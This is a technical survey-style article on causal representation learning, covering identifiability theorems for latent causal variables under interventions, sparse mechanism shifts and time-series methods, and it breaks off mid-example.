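# Causal representation learning as a program for robust generalization

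## What causal representation learning proposes

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a research program in machine learning that aims to learn high-level quantities, and the cause-and-effect relations among them, from the raw observations they produce, such as the pixels of a photograph or the gene counts of a cell. Its proponents expect these models to keep working when conditions change, and to predict what happens when somebody acts on the system. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the program in a long review, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, and *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) traces the term to Schölkopf and his co-authors.

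Most machine learning assumes that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Under that assumption, theory guarantees that several kinds of learner converge to the lowest achievable error, given enough data. The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that may miss a cow on a beach because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in its training set. It also describes two genes that correlate equally well with a trait, where gene A causes the trait and gene B only shares a cause with it. Knocking out A lowers the trait and knocking out B has no effect, but the correlations alone are not enough to tell which gene is which.

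Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, has tools for the gene case, but it normally starts with variables that someone has already chosen and measured. An image is a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel is the position of a cup. CRL tries to learn the variables from the data. Schölkopf and colleagues also replace the i.i.d. assumption with a weaker one, under which new data may follow a different distribution as long as mostly the same causal mechanisms produce it.

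### The vocabulary in one scene

Suppose a camera films a tabletop with a lamp and a solar-powered toy car. The brighter the lamp, the farther the car runs. Two quantities describe the scene, the lamp's brightness B and the car's distance D along its track. A *structural causal model* (SCM) gives each of them as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise:

B := U1

D := f(B, U2)

The noise terms U1 and U2 stand for whatever the model leaves out, such as voltage fluctuations in the lamp and grit on the track. The sign := shows the direction of causation. Turning up the lamp moves the car, but pushing the car does not affect the lamp, so solving the second equation for B would not describe anything that happens on the table. The term *mechanism* refers both to each equation and to the conditional distribution it induces, which is P(B) for the lamp and P(D | B) for the car.

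The learner receives only video frames X = g(B, D), where the *mixing function* g covers everything between the tabletop and the video file, such as the light, lens and sensor. B and D are *latent causal variables*, unobserved quantities that help generate the data and that one can intervene on. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen assume that g is injective, which means that two different states of the scene never give the same frame (this fails if a car can disappear behind the lamp). Their goal is to learn the latent variables, the graph of which variables cause which, and the mechanisms. The term CRL also covers other tasks. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) distinguishes disentangling variables from relating a detailed causal model to a coarser one. The second task is not guaranteed to separate mixed variables.

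An *intervention* is a change to one or more mechanisms. If someone clamps the car at the 10 cm mark, a constant replaces the second equation and the lamp no longer affects D. This is a perfect intervention because it cuts the variable off from its causes. Fitting a weaker motor is an imperfect intervention because the car still responds to light, but less. Intervening also differs from observing. A car far down the track is evidence of a bright lamp, unless someone put it there. An *environment* is a setting that has its own data distribution but shares most mechanisms with other environments, such as a second room with a stronger bulb. Schölkopf and colleagues model environments as interventions on one or several variables or mechanisms, whether or not anyone intended them.

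A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened if something had been different. A worked example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen can be applied to the tabletop. Let D := 3B + U2, with standard normal noise in both equations and both quantities measured from their usual levels. Suppose one run has B = 2 and D = 6.5, and we want to know how far the car would have gone with the lamp at 1. We first infer the noise from the observed run, 6.5 − 3·2 = 0.5, which means the track was slightly fast that day. We then replace the lamp's equation with B := 1 and recompute the distance as 3·1 + 0.5 = 3.5. For a new run with the lamp at 1, we would instead forecast a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, because that run's noise is still unknown. Some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific because nobody can observe results like the 3.5.

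Schölkopf and colleagues rank models by which of these questions they can answer. A purely statistical model supports only prediction under fixed conditions. A causal graph with its conditional distributions also supports predictions under intervention, and a full SCM also supports counterfactuals. They mark the statistical model as learnable from data but put a question mark beside the causal ones.

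### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues base the claim that a causal description should survive a change of conditions better than any other on the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. According to this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one mechanism therefore leaves the others unchanged. A new bulb changes P(B), for example, but the motor responds to light exactly as before. Knowing one mechanism also gives no knowledge of another, so a complete record of the lamp's brightness contains no information about how the motor responds to light.

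Independence here is a property of the mechanisms, so the variables may still be strongly dependent. With the numbers above, B and D correlate at about 0.95. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) calls the principle informal at the outset and cites one way to make it exact using description length, where two mechanisms are independent if their shortest joint description is just their separate descriptions put together.

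Schölkopf and colleagues give the real example of altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distributions differ. The dependence of temperature on altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. A model of the Austrian data that stores P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) can therefore reuse the second part in Switzerland. A model that stores P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) describes the Austrian data equally well, but neither part can be reused.

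This leads to the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis that a small change of distribution usually alters only a few mechanisms. The hypothesis applies to the causal way of splitting up a distribution and fails for others, as in the tabletop example. Fitting a steadier lamp reduces the variance of B from 1 to 1/9 but leaves the rule D := 3B + U2 unchanged. In the reverse description, P(D) and P(B | D), both parts change. The variance of D drops from 10 to 2, and the best linear guess of B from D goes from 0.3·D to about 0.17·D. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that after a shift, a causal model needs adjustment only in the affected modules, whereas a non-causal model needs fine-tuning as a whole.

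Whether a change counts as sparse therefore depends on the choice of variables. Dimming the lamp, for example, may change every pixel of the video. Schölkopf and colleagues propose using the hypothesis as a training signal, so that a learner favors encodings of the video in which only a few mechanisms differ between environments.

The original wording of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is hedged ("small" changes, "usually", "tend to") and gives no rate, so researchers have had to make it more precise to prove results with it. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, take it to mean that few causal conditionals change between environments. They show that if this holds, a score based on counting such changes finds the whole causal graph with high probability, though this assumes the causal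 variables are already given. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that between two contexts, each variable's mechanism changes with a probability above 0 and below 0.5, independently of the rest. It also distinguishes shifts in the underlying mechanisms from the shifts observed when some common causes are hidden. A change in one hidden cause may make several observed variables appear to shift together, so sparse shifts in the underlying mechanisms do not guarantee sparse shifts among the observed variables.

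*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) starts from actions. If X causes Y, changing P(Y) while keeping P(X | Y) fixed takes a contrived action; on the tabletop, one would have to swap the bulb and retune the motor together. This supports the asymmetry. Elementary actions change at most one mechanism, but a change to a single mechanism need not be an elementary action, or even be achievable through a chain of them. A shift that changes only one mechanism in the model may therefore never occur in practice.

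### The three problems

Schölkopf and colleagues describe three problems that CRL should solve.

Learning disentangled variables means finding the latent causal variables, and the mechanisms linking them, from images alone. The proposed architecture has three stages. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of noise values, a middle stage runs these through the structural equations to obtain the causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. The network is trained to make its output match its input. If the causal graph is unknown, the middle stage tends to merge with the decoder, and the graph becomes an unspecified part of one large network.

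Earlier work on disentanglement mostly looked for statistically independent factors, which amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues object that a useful representation may need to separate factors that are dependent. For example, a fork and a knife appear together, but the representation should treat them as separate objects that can be moved separately. Learning to match input to output is not enough to find the right variables, because infinitely many sets of latent variables fit i.i.d. data equally well. Latent variables are called identifiable when this ambiguity can be resolved. Which variables a learner can extract, and how finely, depends on the shifts and interventions in its data.

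*Transferable mechanisms.* Data for any one task and computing power are both limited, so a system that handles many tasks will have to reuse parts. If the world is modular, the model should have matching modules. Their example is daylight, which varies in brightness over several orders of magnitude. A visual system does better with one component that factors out the lighting and one set of face recognizers than with a separate set of recognizers for each lighting condition. The lighting component has to play the same role in the model that lighting plays in the world, but it need not simulate the physics of clouds and sun.

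*World models that support intervention.* Deep networks preserve the statistical properties of their data without accounting for the effects of actions. To plan, an agent needs a model in which it can try out an action before taking it. Schölkopf and colleagues borrow the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's description of thinking as acting in an imagined space. In the tabletop example, a network trained on undisturbed video could learn that a far-off car goes with a bright picture. If it were then used to predict what happens when a hand pushes the car forward, it might well predict a brighter lamp, even though pushing the car doesn't affect the lamp.

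The three problems are not equally hard, and the second and third depend on the first. One can reuse the lighting module, or simulate how the scene would change if the car were pushed, only once something in the model corresponds to lighting or to the car.

### The case for robustness, in numbers

The hope that causal variables make predictions sturdier has a small worked example behind it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use three variables in a chain. Let V1 cause Y and let Y cause V2, each step adding independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

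V1 := N1

Y := V1 + N2

V2 := Y + N3

The task is to predict Y from V1 and V2. Least squares on the training data gives the rule (V1 + V2)/2, which has error (N2 − N3)/2 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting Y from the cause V1 alone gives error N2 and a mean squared error of 1. Using the effect V2 as well therefore halves the mean squared error on data like the training data, and any method that minimizes training error will use it.

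Now suppose someone sets V2 to 10. The first rule predicts V1/2 + 5, so its error becomes V1/2 + N2 − 5, and its mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 25 = 26.25. The cause-only rule's mean squared error is still 1, since nothing it depends on has changed.

The same equations give the errors for other changes, and they do not all favour the causal rule:

| Change after training | Error of (V1 + V2)/2 | Error of V1 alone |
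|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise in V2 doubles to variance 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| V2 set to 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| V2 set to 10 | 26.25 | 1 |
| V1 set to 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y's own equation gains a constant 3 | 2.75 | 10 |

The mixed rule still predicts better than the causal rule if the shift affects V1, or if it disturbs V2 mildly, until the noise variance in V2 exceeds 3. When the mechanism of Y changes, the causal rule does much worse, because V2 reflects the change and V1 does not. The causal rule protects against interventions on the effect, V2, but its error is 0.5 higher in ordinary conditions. The strongest argument for it is its worst-case error. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to V1 and V2 but only a bounded change to the noise in Y, and under those conditions the causal rule is the only one whose error cannot grow without limit.

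They also show how a learner might notice the difference. If the noise in V1 and in Y has variance s instead of 1, the least-squares weight on V2 is s/(s + 1), which is about 0.91 in an environment with s = 10 and 0.95 in one with s = 20. In the regression on V1 alone, the weight is 1 in both environments. A relation that stays the same across environments is a candidate for a causal one, and pooling the environments into a single dataset removes that clue.

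### Recovery and robustness as separate claims

In the chain example the learner is given V1 and V2, but in CRL it observes only X = g(V1, V2). An encoding of X that loses no information could consist of the sum A = V1 + V2 and the difference C = V1 − V2. The training optimum in these coordinates is A/2, which uses only one of the two features. Setting V2 to 10 changes both features, and the error is again 26.25. The robust rule is (A + C)/2, which equals V1, but nothing in the training error favors it.

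This argument for recovering the variables rests on two claims, that the latent variables can be recovered from realistic data and that a model which has recovered them is more robust. Either could be true without the other. A learner that has separated V1 and V2 will still settle on (V1 + V2)/2 if it only minimizes training error, because separation makes the better rule available but does not select it. Conversely, a feature that drops V2 and keeps an invertible function of V1, such as its cube, is enough for the robust prediction, even though the learner has found neither V2 nor the causal graph.

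In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged that little of this was settled. They noted that there was no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, that the usual split into training and test sets may not suffice for judging causal claims, and that scalable algorithms were often missing even for well-understood cases. They also considered the obvious alternative of training one huge model on enough varied data, but objected that nobody can check beforehand whether the data are varied enough. For future work, they called for "compelling evidence" that causal representations generalize and transfer better than statistical ones on real-world tasks.

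## Proofs about passive data and interventions

An algorithm can find the lamp and the car in a video only if the video contains enough information to pick them out. Whether it does is a question of *identifiability*. A statistical model is strictly identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. Representation learning cannot meet that standard, because nobody observes the latent variables, so their labels and units are arbitrary. Theorists instead list the differences between models that they regard as harmless, and call the latent variables identifiable if all models that fit the data and satisfy the assumptions differ only in those ways.

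*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows a CRL solution to differ from the true representation in two ways. It may relabel the variables, as long as the relabelling maps the true causal graph onto the learned one. It may also apply a separate smooth invertible function to each variable. In the tabletop example, a learner could list the car before the lamp, measure distance in inches and stretch the brightness scale, but it could not report the sum of brightness and distance as one variable or reverse the causal arrow.

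More interventional data cannot determine the labels or scales of the true variables. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors prove that for every intervention on the true variables, there is an intervention on relabelled and rescaled versions of them that changes the same number of mechanisms and produces the same observations.

With arbitrary units, the learned model cannot predict how many centimetres the car will move, but it can be used to measure how strongly the lamp affects the car. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure this strength by comparing the actual distribution with the one that would result from cutting the arrow and feeding the effect an independent copy of its cause. For D := 3B + U2, the strength is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, whatever the units. With a weaker motor, D := B + U2, it falls to about 0.35. A change in the motor would therefore be detectable in the learned representation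 even without calibration.

### Why passive data are not enough

Passive data here means a single i.i.d. dataset, such as video of a table that nobody touches. Even if someone measured B and D directly, such data would in general identify only a set of causal graphs that imply the same independence relations. The graphs B → D and D → B both imply no independence relations, so the data would not determine the direction of the arrow without further assumptions.

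The problem is worse when the variables are hidden. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is a simpler task, in which the latent variables are independent and the learner only has to unmix them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that this task has no unique solution once the mixing can be nonlinear, because any two quantities can be turned into independent variables. For brightness B and distance D, the first variable can be the percentile of B among all frames, and the second the percentile of D among frames with the same B. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, and they are independent. Starting with D and then ranking B among frames with the same D gives another independent pair. The two pairs are not rescalings of each other, and a learner cannot use independence to choose between them.

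Locatello and co-authors drew the same conclusion about disentanglement in *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations* (2019). Methods that search unlabelled images for independent factors need a further assumption about the data or the model.

Since B = U1 and D = 3·U1 + U2, each frame g(B, D) is also a function of the two noise terms. A learner could therefore report U1 and U2 as the latent variables instead of the causal variables B and D, draw no arrow between them, absorb the structural equations into the mixing function, and still fit the video exactly. This solution replaces the car's position with the part of it that the lamp doesn't explain, such as the effect of grit on the track.

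Some results for passive data exist, but they restrict the mixing. If the mixing is linear and the independent sources are not Gaussian, ICA has a unique solution. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the value of one coordinate limits the range of the other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) lists several results that extend this to causally related variables. A typical one assumes linear non-Gaussian relations and at least two "pure children" for each latent variable, meaning measurements that depend on that variable alone. A questionnaire with two questions devoted to each trait might qualify, but a video usually does not, because the same pixel may depend on the lamp, the car and the camera.

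### How an intervention breaks a tie

Suppose Z1 and Z2 are independent standard normal variables, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2

W1 and W2 each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They too are independent standard normals, so no amount of passive data can distinguish the two pairs.

Suppose an intervention raises the variance of Z1 from 1 to 4. Both rotated variables then have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The W description has no arrow between W1 and W2, so intervening on one would have left the other's variance at 1. The new data therefore can't be explained by an intervention on only one of the rotated variables. Among all rotations of the Z axes, only quarter turns still allow a single-variable explanation, and these just swap the variables or flip their signs.

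The argument assumes a strict form of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, in which exactly one mechanism changes per environment. If the variances of both Z1 and Z2 had risen to 4, the rotated pair would also have had variances of 4 and no covariance, so the new environment would not have helped distinguish it from the original pair.

### Why the intervention should be perfect

Causally related variables need more than a change of variance. Suppose a learner on the tabletop has found B but is unsure what to report as the car variable. The candidates are D itself, the combination D − 3B (which equals the grit term U2 in undisturbed video) and the combination D + B. Four interventions test them differently:

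| Intervention | D | D − 3B | D + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier lamp | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rougher track (only U2 changes) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Weaker motor, D := 2B + U2 | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Car placed at random, ignoring the lamp | Fits | Fails | Fails |

A candidate fits if a change to one mechanism explains the new data without adding an arrow. In the last row, the change must also cut the variable off from the lamp. The weaker motor rules out D − 3B, which was independent of the lamp but now equals −B + U2. D + B still fits because its rule only changes from 4B + U2 to 3B + U2. When someone places the car at random, D no longer depends on the lamp, but D + B still does. If the learner may assume that the intervention was perfect, only D remains.

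Imperfect interventions therefore leave a variable mixed with its causes, which can add false arrows to the learned graph. Suppose the car also rings a bell whose loudness is 2D plus noise. In terms of S = D + B, the loudness is 2S − 2B plus noise, so the learned graph gains a direct arrow from the lamp to the bell. Squires and colleagues prove that imperfect interventions identify the graph only up to its *transitive closure*, which shows whether one variable is upstream of another but not whether the effect is direct. Even this requires interventions on non-root variables to change how those variables depend on their causes, as the weaker motor does, and not just the noise.

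### Linear models and what can be relaxed

Squires and colleagues prove their main result for a linear causal model and a linear mixing function. With d latent variables, an observational environment and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover the variables and the graph. In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. In their numerical example, one latent variable causes another, and the only intervention reduces the variance of the cause from 1 to 1/4. A model with no arrow between the two variables reproduces the covariance matrices of both environments exactly.

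The proof compares *precision matrices*, the inverses of covariance matrices. For B and D, these are:

| Environment | Precision matrix | Difference from undisturbed | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | [10, −3; −3, 1] | | |
| Lamp variance reduced to 1/9 | [18, −3; −3, 1] | [8, 0; 0, 0] | 1 |
| Car placed at random with variance 1 | [1, 0; 0, 1] | [−9, 3; 3, 0] | 2 |

(Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.) Intervening on a variable that has no causes changes the matrix by a rank-1 difference, and intervening on any other variable changes it by a rank-2 difference. Linear mixing doesn't alter these ranks, so a learner can compute them from the observations. The rank-1 difference also shows which combination of observations measures the lamp. The proof then works down the graph, from causes to effects.

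Linear mixing poorly describes how a camera forms images. Averaging two frames, one with the car at 0 cm and one with it at 20 cm, gives a picture of two faint cars rather than one car at 10 cm. Several papers from 2022 and 2023 relaxed the assumptions about either the mixing or the causal model.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan et al., 2022) allows the mixing to be a polynomial and the causal model to be nonlinear, but requires do-interventions, which hold a variable at a constant. Suppose a learner has already reduced the problem to an unknown linear combination of B and D. In video with the car clamped at 10 cm, the only combinations that stay constant are multiples of D, so this video is enough to find the car's position up to scale and shift.

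Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, assume linear mixing but allow many nonlinear causal models, including mechanisms that are two-layer neural networks. They use the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the density. Interventions change the score, and a valid unmixing makes the latent variables' score change as little as possible between environments, so the learner can search for an unmixing that minimizes these changes.

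*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite trade. The mixing can be almost any smooth function that keeps different states distinct, but the latent variables must follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so the difference in log-density between two environments is a quadratic function of the latent variables, whatever the mixing function. Buchholz and colleagues show that this reduces the unknown mixing to an unknown linear map, then extend an argument by Squires and colleagues to finish the proof. The result recovers the graph, the targets and the variables up to order and scale when interventions are perfect, but only the causal order when they are imperfect.

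| Work | Causal model | Mixing | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | Nonlinear | Polynomial | One do-intervention per variable |
| Varici and colleagues | Broad nonlinear class | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | One perfect intervention per variable |
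| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | General | General | One perfect intervention per variable, with a genericity condition |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | General | General | Two distinct perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs |

Every row requires an intervention on every latent variable, and no row allows an intervention to affect several variables at once.

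### The nonparametric theorems

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no parametric form for the causal mechanisms or the mixing. Their theorem for two variables requires one observational dataset and, for each variable, one dataset from a perfect intervention on it. The learner is told which dataset is observational but not which variable each intervention affected. All densities must be smooth and positive everywhere, and the causal model must be *faithful*, meaning that no causal influences happen to cancel out. The theorem places two further conditions on the interventions.

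The first condition is that each intervention changes its mechanism everywhere, meaning that the ratio of the new mechanism to the old, p̃(v)/p(v | causes), has a nonzero derivative in v at every point. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian root variable satisfies this condition. Raising its variance from 1 to 4, as in the rotation example, fails only at the mean, where the derivative is zero.

The second is the genericity condition. Let V1 be the possible cause and V2 the possible effect, and let r = p̃(V2)/p(V2 | V1). There must be some continuous function φ for which the average of φ(r) differs between the observational data and the data in which V1 was changed. The average of r is 1 in both, so φ has to be another function, such as the square. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors argue that the condition fails only if the old and new mechanisms are finely tuned to each other.

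The proof divides the density of the frames filmed under a changed lamp by the density of the undisturbed frames. This cancels everything the two environments share, including the camera's distortion, and leaves p̃(B)/p(B), which depends only on the brightness B. In a rival solution where the same change acts on a variable Z1, the ratio depends only on Z1. The two ratios must agree on every frame, and since the brightness ratio has no flat points, B must be a function of Z1 alone.

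In the frames where the car is placed at random, its position has the same distribution at every brightness, in both the true description and the rival one. A smooth map that turns one fixed distribution into another at every brightness cannot itself vary with brightness, so the rival description's second variable is a rescaled car position. This step needs a perfect intervention, because otherwise both distributions could still vary with the lamp.

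A rival model might also match the lamp's intervention to its car variable and the car's intervention to its lamp variable. The equations alone allow this mismatch, so the genericity condition is included to rule it out. With n variables, there are n! − 1 ways to mismatch the targets, which is 5 for three variables and more than 3.6 million for ten.

The theorem for any number of variables avoids the problem by requiring more data, with at least two distinct perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but not what the target is. The theorem does not require an observational dataset or the genericity condition. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough here too, but have not proved it.

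One can dispute how "unknown" the targets are. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. If datasets 1 and 2 are known to share a target, the learner can name it "variable 1". They also cite a 2024 theorem by Varici's group that likewise covers general mixing and general causal models but needs no known pairs, though it still requires perfect interventions on single variables.

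### What the other assumptions do

The theorem for any number of variables assumes that the learner knows how many latent variables there are. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because any hidden common cause of two latent variables must also be counted as a latent variable. For example, if fluctuations in the mains voltage affect both the lamp and an electric fan on the table, the voltage must be counted too. There can be many such causes, and each must also have a detectable effect on the frame. Some of the more restricted theorems don't require knowing the number in advance. In the linear setting, for example, it equals the rank of the covariance matrix.

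Invertible mixing ensures that each frame contains enough information to recover the state of the scene. If the lamp hides the car in some frames, no intervention on the car can recover its position from them. Most of these proofs also assume that the mixing adds no noise, so the same state always gives the same frame. Buchholz and colleagues show that their result extends to noise that is independent of the scene, because the learner can remove the noise's effect on the distribution before applying the theorem.

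The mixing function must also stay the same across environments. If each dataset came from a different camera, the learner would have to analyze each one separately, and the impossibility results for passive data would apply again.

Single targets are perhaps the hardest assumption to meet in practice. Squires and colleagues give the example of cells exposed to different small molecules, where the assumption means that each molecule modifies exactly one cellular mechanism. Their strongest result also requires the molecule to disrupt that mechanism completely. They don't expect all molecules to be so selective and suggest filtering for the ones that are. (Whether a real treatment counts as an intervention on a learned variable at all is a separate conceptual question.)

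### The number of environments and samples

With single-variable interventions, the number of environments needed grows linearly with the number of latent variables. A scene with 50 latent variables needs 50 interventional datasets under most of the theorems above, and 100 under the general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. The lower bound of Squires and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. The variables being hidden is not the main reason for the growth, since single-variable experiments require d − 1 interventions in the worst case even when all d variables are observed.

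Another objection is that identifiability theorems assume exact knowledge of each environment's distribution, which amounts to infinite data. We can't use them to predict how accurate an estimate from a thousand frames would be. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used 200,000 samples per environment to test their theorem on two simulated variables. Their method also fits a separate model for each combination of graph and intervention targets, which they describe as intractable even for a moderate number of variables.

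Far fewer environments can be enough if each intervention affects many variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that a number proportional to log d is enough, even if the learner doesn't know the targets. This growth rate is the best possible, because experimenters need on the order of log d interventions even when they observe all the variables and know all the targets.

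The theorem requires a *separating* design, which means that for any two variables, one environment targets the first without the second and another targets the second without the first. Suppose a scene has six latent variables and four interventional environments, and each variable is held constant in a different pair of environments. The variable held constant in environments 1 and 2 is then the only one that varies in both 3 and 4. In each environment, the pixels vary only along the directions in image space that belong to the variables that still vary. Intersecting the directions available in environments 3 and 4 leaves a single direction, which is that variable's contribution to the image. The learner doesn't need to be given the list of targets, because it can infer them from the dimensions of such intersections.

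Four interventional environments can separate at most 6 variables in this way, ten can separate 252, and thirteen can separate 1,716. A system with 1,000 latent variables would thus need 13 interventional environments instead of 1,000, but each environment would have to hold roughly 460 variables constant at once. If each variable were a target in only two environments, 46 environments would be enough, and each would fix about 43 variables. Lee and his co-authors point to CRISPR gene-editing experiments that perturb several genes at the same time, but fixing even 43 variables at once would still be difficult.

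Lee and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. Let p be the number of observed quantities, n the total number of samples, and r the largest number of latent variables left free in any environment. With high probability, and if the mixing is well behaved, the typical error in each variable's contribution to the image is at most a constant times √(r·log(pn)/n). Quadrupling the data roughly halves this bound. The only earlier bound they know of, by Acartürk and colleagues in 2024, covers only single-variable interventions and shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

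Recovering the exact graph is harder. The weakest causal effect has to exceed a constant times √(d²·log(pn)/n), so doubling the number of latent variables requires about four times as many samples. With 100 latent variables, 10,000 pixels and a million samples, the square root is about 0.48. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so this shows only how the requirement scales, but it suggests that recovering weak effects among many variables would require very large datasets.

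These gains come from a return to restrictive models. The causal model must be linear, and the mixing must be linear and noise-free, which rules out the moving car. Interventions must remove all influence of a variable's causes as well as the variable's own noise. To find the graph, the learner also needs observational data under two noise settings, with a different ratio of noise variances for each variable. The paper answers the objections about environments and samples for this class of models, but its methods do not yet extend to nonlinear images.

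### Environments that nobody designed

Ng and colleagues address the complaint that real changes are rarely clean. Their theorem covers "general environments", where changes can be perfect or imperfect, can affect several variables together, and need no known targets or pairs. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function. They still recover the full causal graph, which earlier work with general mixing had achieved only with cleaner interventions.

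The extra information comes from the shape of the causal mechanisms. Suppose the car's distance is D := f(B) + U2, where f is nonlinear and U2 is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The log-density contains the term −(D − f(B))²/(2σ²). Its second derivative in D is −1/σ² at every brightness B, so any third derivative that differentiates twice in D is zero. This holds for every variable that causes nothing else. The corresponding derivatives for the lamp's brightness are generally not zero, because B appears inside f. If the environments differ enough, the learner can use this difference to find a variable at the end of the causal order, identify its causes, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

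The learner recovers the variables less precisely than the graph. Each variable may remain mixed with its *surrounding parents*, the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. If a variable has no effects, all its direct causes are surrounding parents. On the tabletop, the learner would find the arrow from lamp to car and recover the brightness, but its car variable could still be any mixture of distance and brightness. In a chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, it recovers Z1 and Z2 separately, but Z3 may stay mixed with Z2. Ng and his co-authors confirmed this pattern in simulations with three latent variables.

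The theorem also requires more environments than the theorems for clean interventions do. The count depends on the number of variables, on how many pairs and triples of them remain directly dependent given all the others, and on how many have no effects. The lamp and the car require 8 environments, compared with 3 in the two-variable theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. A chain of ten variables requires 56, and ten variables with every possible arrow require about 280. The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, which is hard to verify when the variables are hidden.

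Finally, the noise must be Gaussian, and the mechanisms cannot all be linear in every environment. An extension lets the noise variance depend on the causes. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, every third derivative is zero, so the signal disappears. The theorem therefore does not cover the rule D := 3B + U2, although Buchholz and colleagues can handle it given a perfect intervention on each variable.

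## Proofs about time series and paired observations

Most theorems about interventions require an intervention on every latent variable. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) groups recent CRL methods by the extra information they use, which includes interventions, temporal structure, multiple views of the same scene, hierarchical structure and restrictions on the causal graph. Temporal structure and multiple views are attractive because ordinary recordings often contain them, but using either one requires an assumption about the recording in place of an experiment.

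### Changing noise

Suppose the lamp in one video frame affects the car only in the next frame. The lamp's brightness and the car's distance are then independent given the previous frame, because each depends only on that frame and its own noise. This makes the problem a form of nonlinear ICA, which a single dataset is not enough to solve. But the previous frame serves as an *auxiliary variable*, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables, so one recording works like many datasets with different distributions.

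A simpler auxiliary variable is the segment of the recording that a frame comes from. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent normal variables with mean 0, and let their variances be 1 and 1 in the first segment, 4 and 2 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. Compared with the first segment, the log-density of a frame differs by

second segment: (3/8)·Z1² + (1/4)·Z2² + constant

third segment: (1/4)·Z1² + (3/8)·Z2² + constant

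The camera's distortion cancels out of these differences, as it did in the proofs about interventions. *Time-contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, estimates the differences by training a classifier to tell which segment a frame came from. The differences are linear mixtures of Z1² and Z2², which are independent and not Gaussian, so linear ICA can separate them. This gives the size of Z1 and Z2 in every frame, but not their signs.

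Both variances changed at once here, so nobody had to intervene on one variable at a time. But the variances had to change in different proportions. If they had been 2 and 2 in the second segment and 4 and 4 in the third, both differences would be multiples of Z1² + Z2², which stays the same when the axes are rotated.

Khemakhem and co-authors built the same idea into the *identifiable variational autoencoder* in 2020. In a variational autoencoder, one network encodes an image as a distribution over latent variables, and another reconstructs the image from those variables. The networks are trained with a *prior*, an assumed distribution for the latent variables. In the identifiable version, the prior depends on the auxiliary variable, and the latent variables are independent given its value. *TRACE* (2026), a method for mechanisms that change continuously, still bases its proofs on this framework.

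### Sparse dynamics

If only the means change and the Gaussian noise stays constant, the log-density differences are linear in Z1 and Z2. The learner then recovers only an unknown linear mixture of two variables that are Gaussian given the past, which linear ICA cannot separate.

Lachapelle and co-authors proposed a way out in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022), which is to prefer the encoding with the fewest arrows between time steps. Suppose each variable depends only on its own past, with independent noise of equal variance:

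Z1 (next) = 0.9·Z1 + noise

Z2 (next) = 0.5·Z2 + noise

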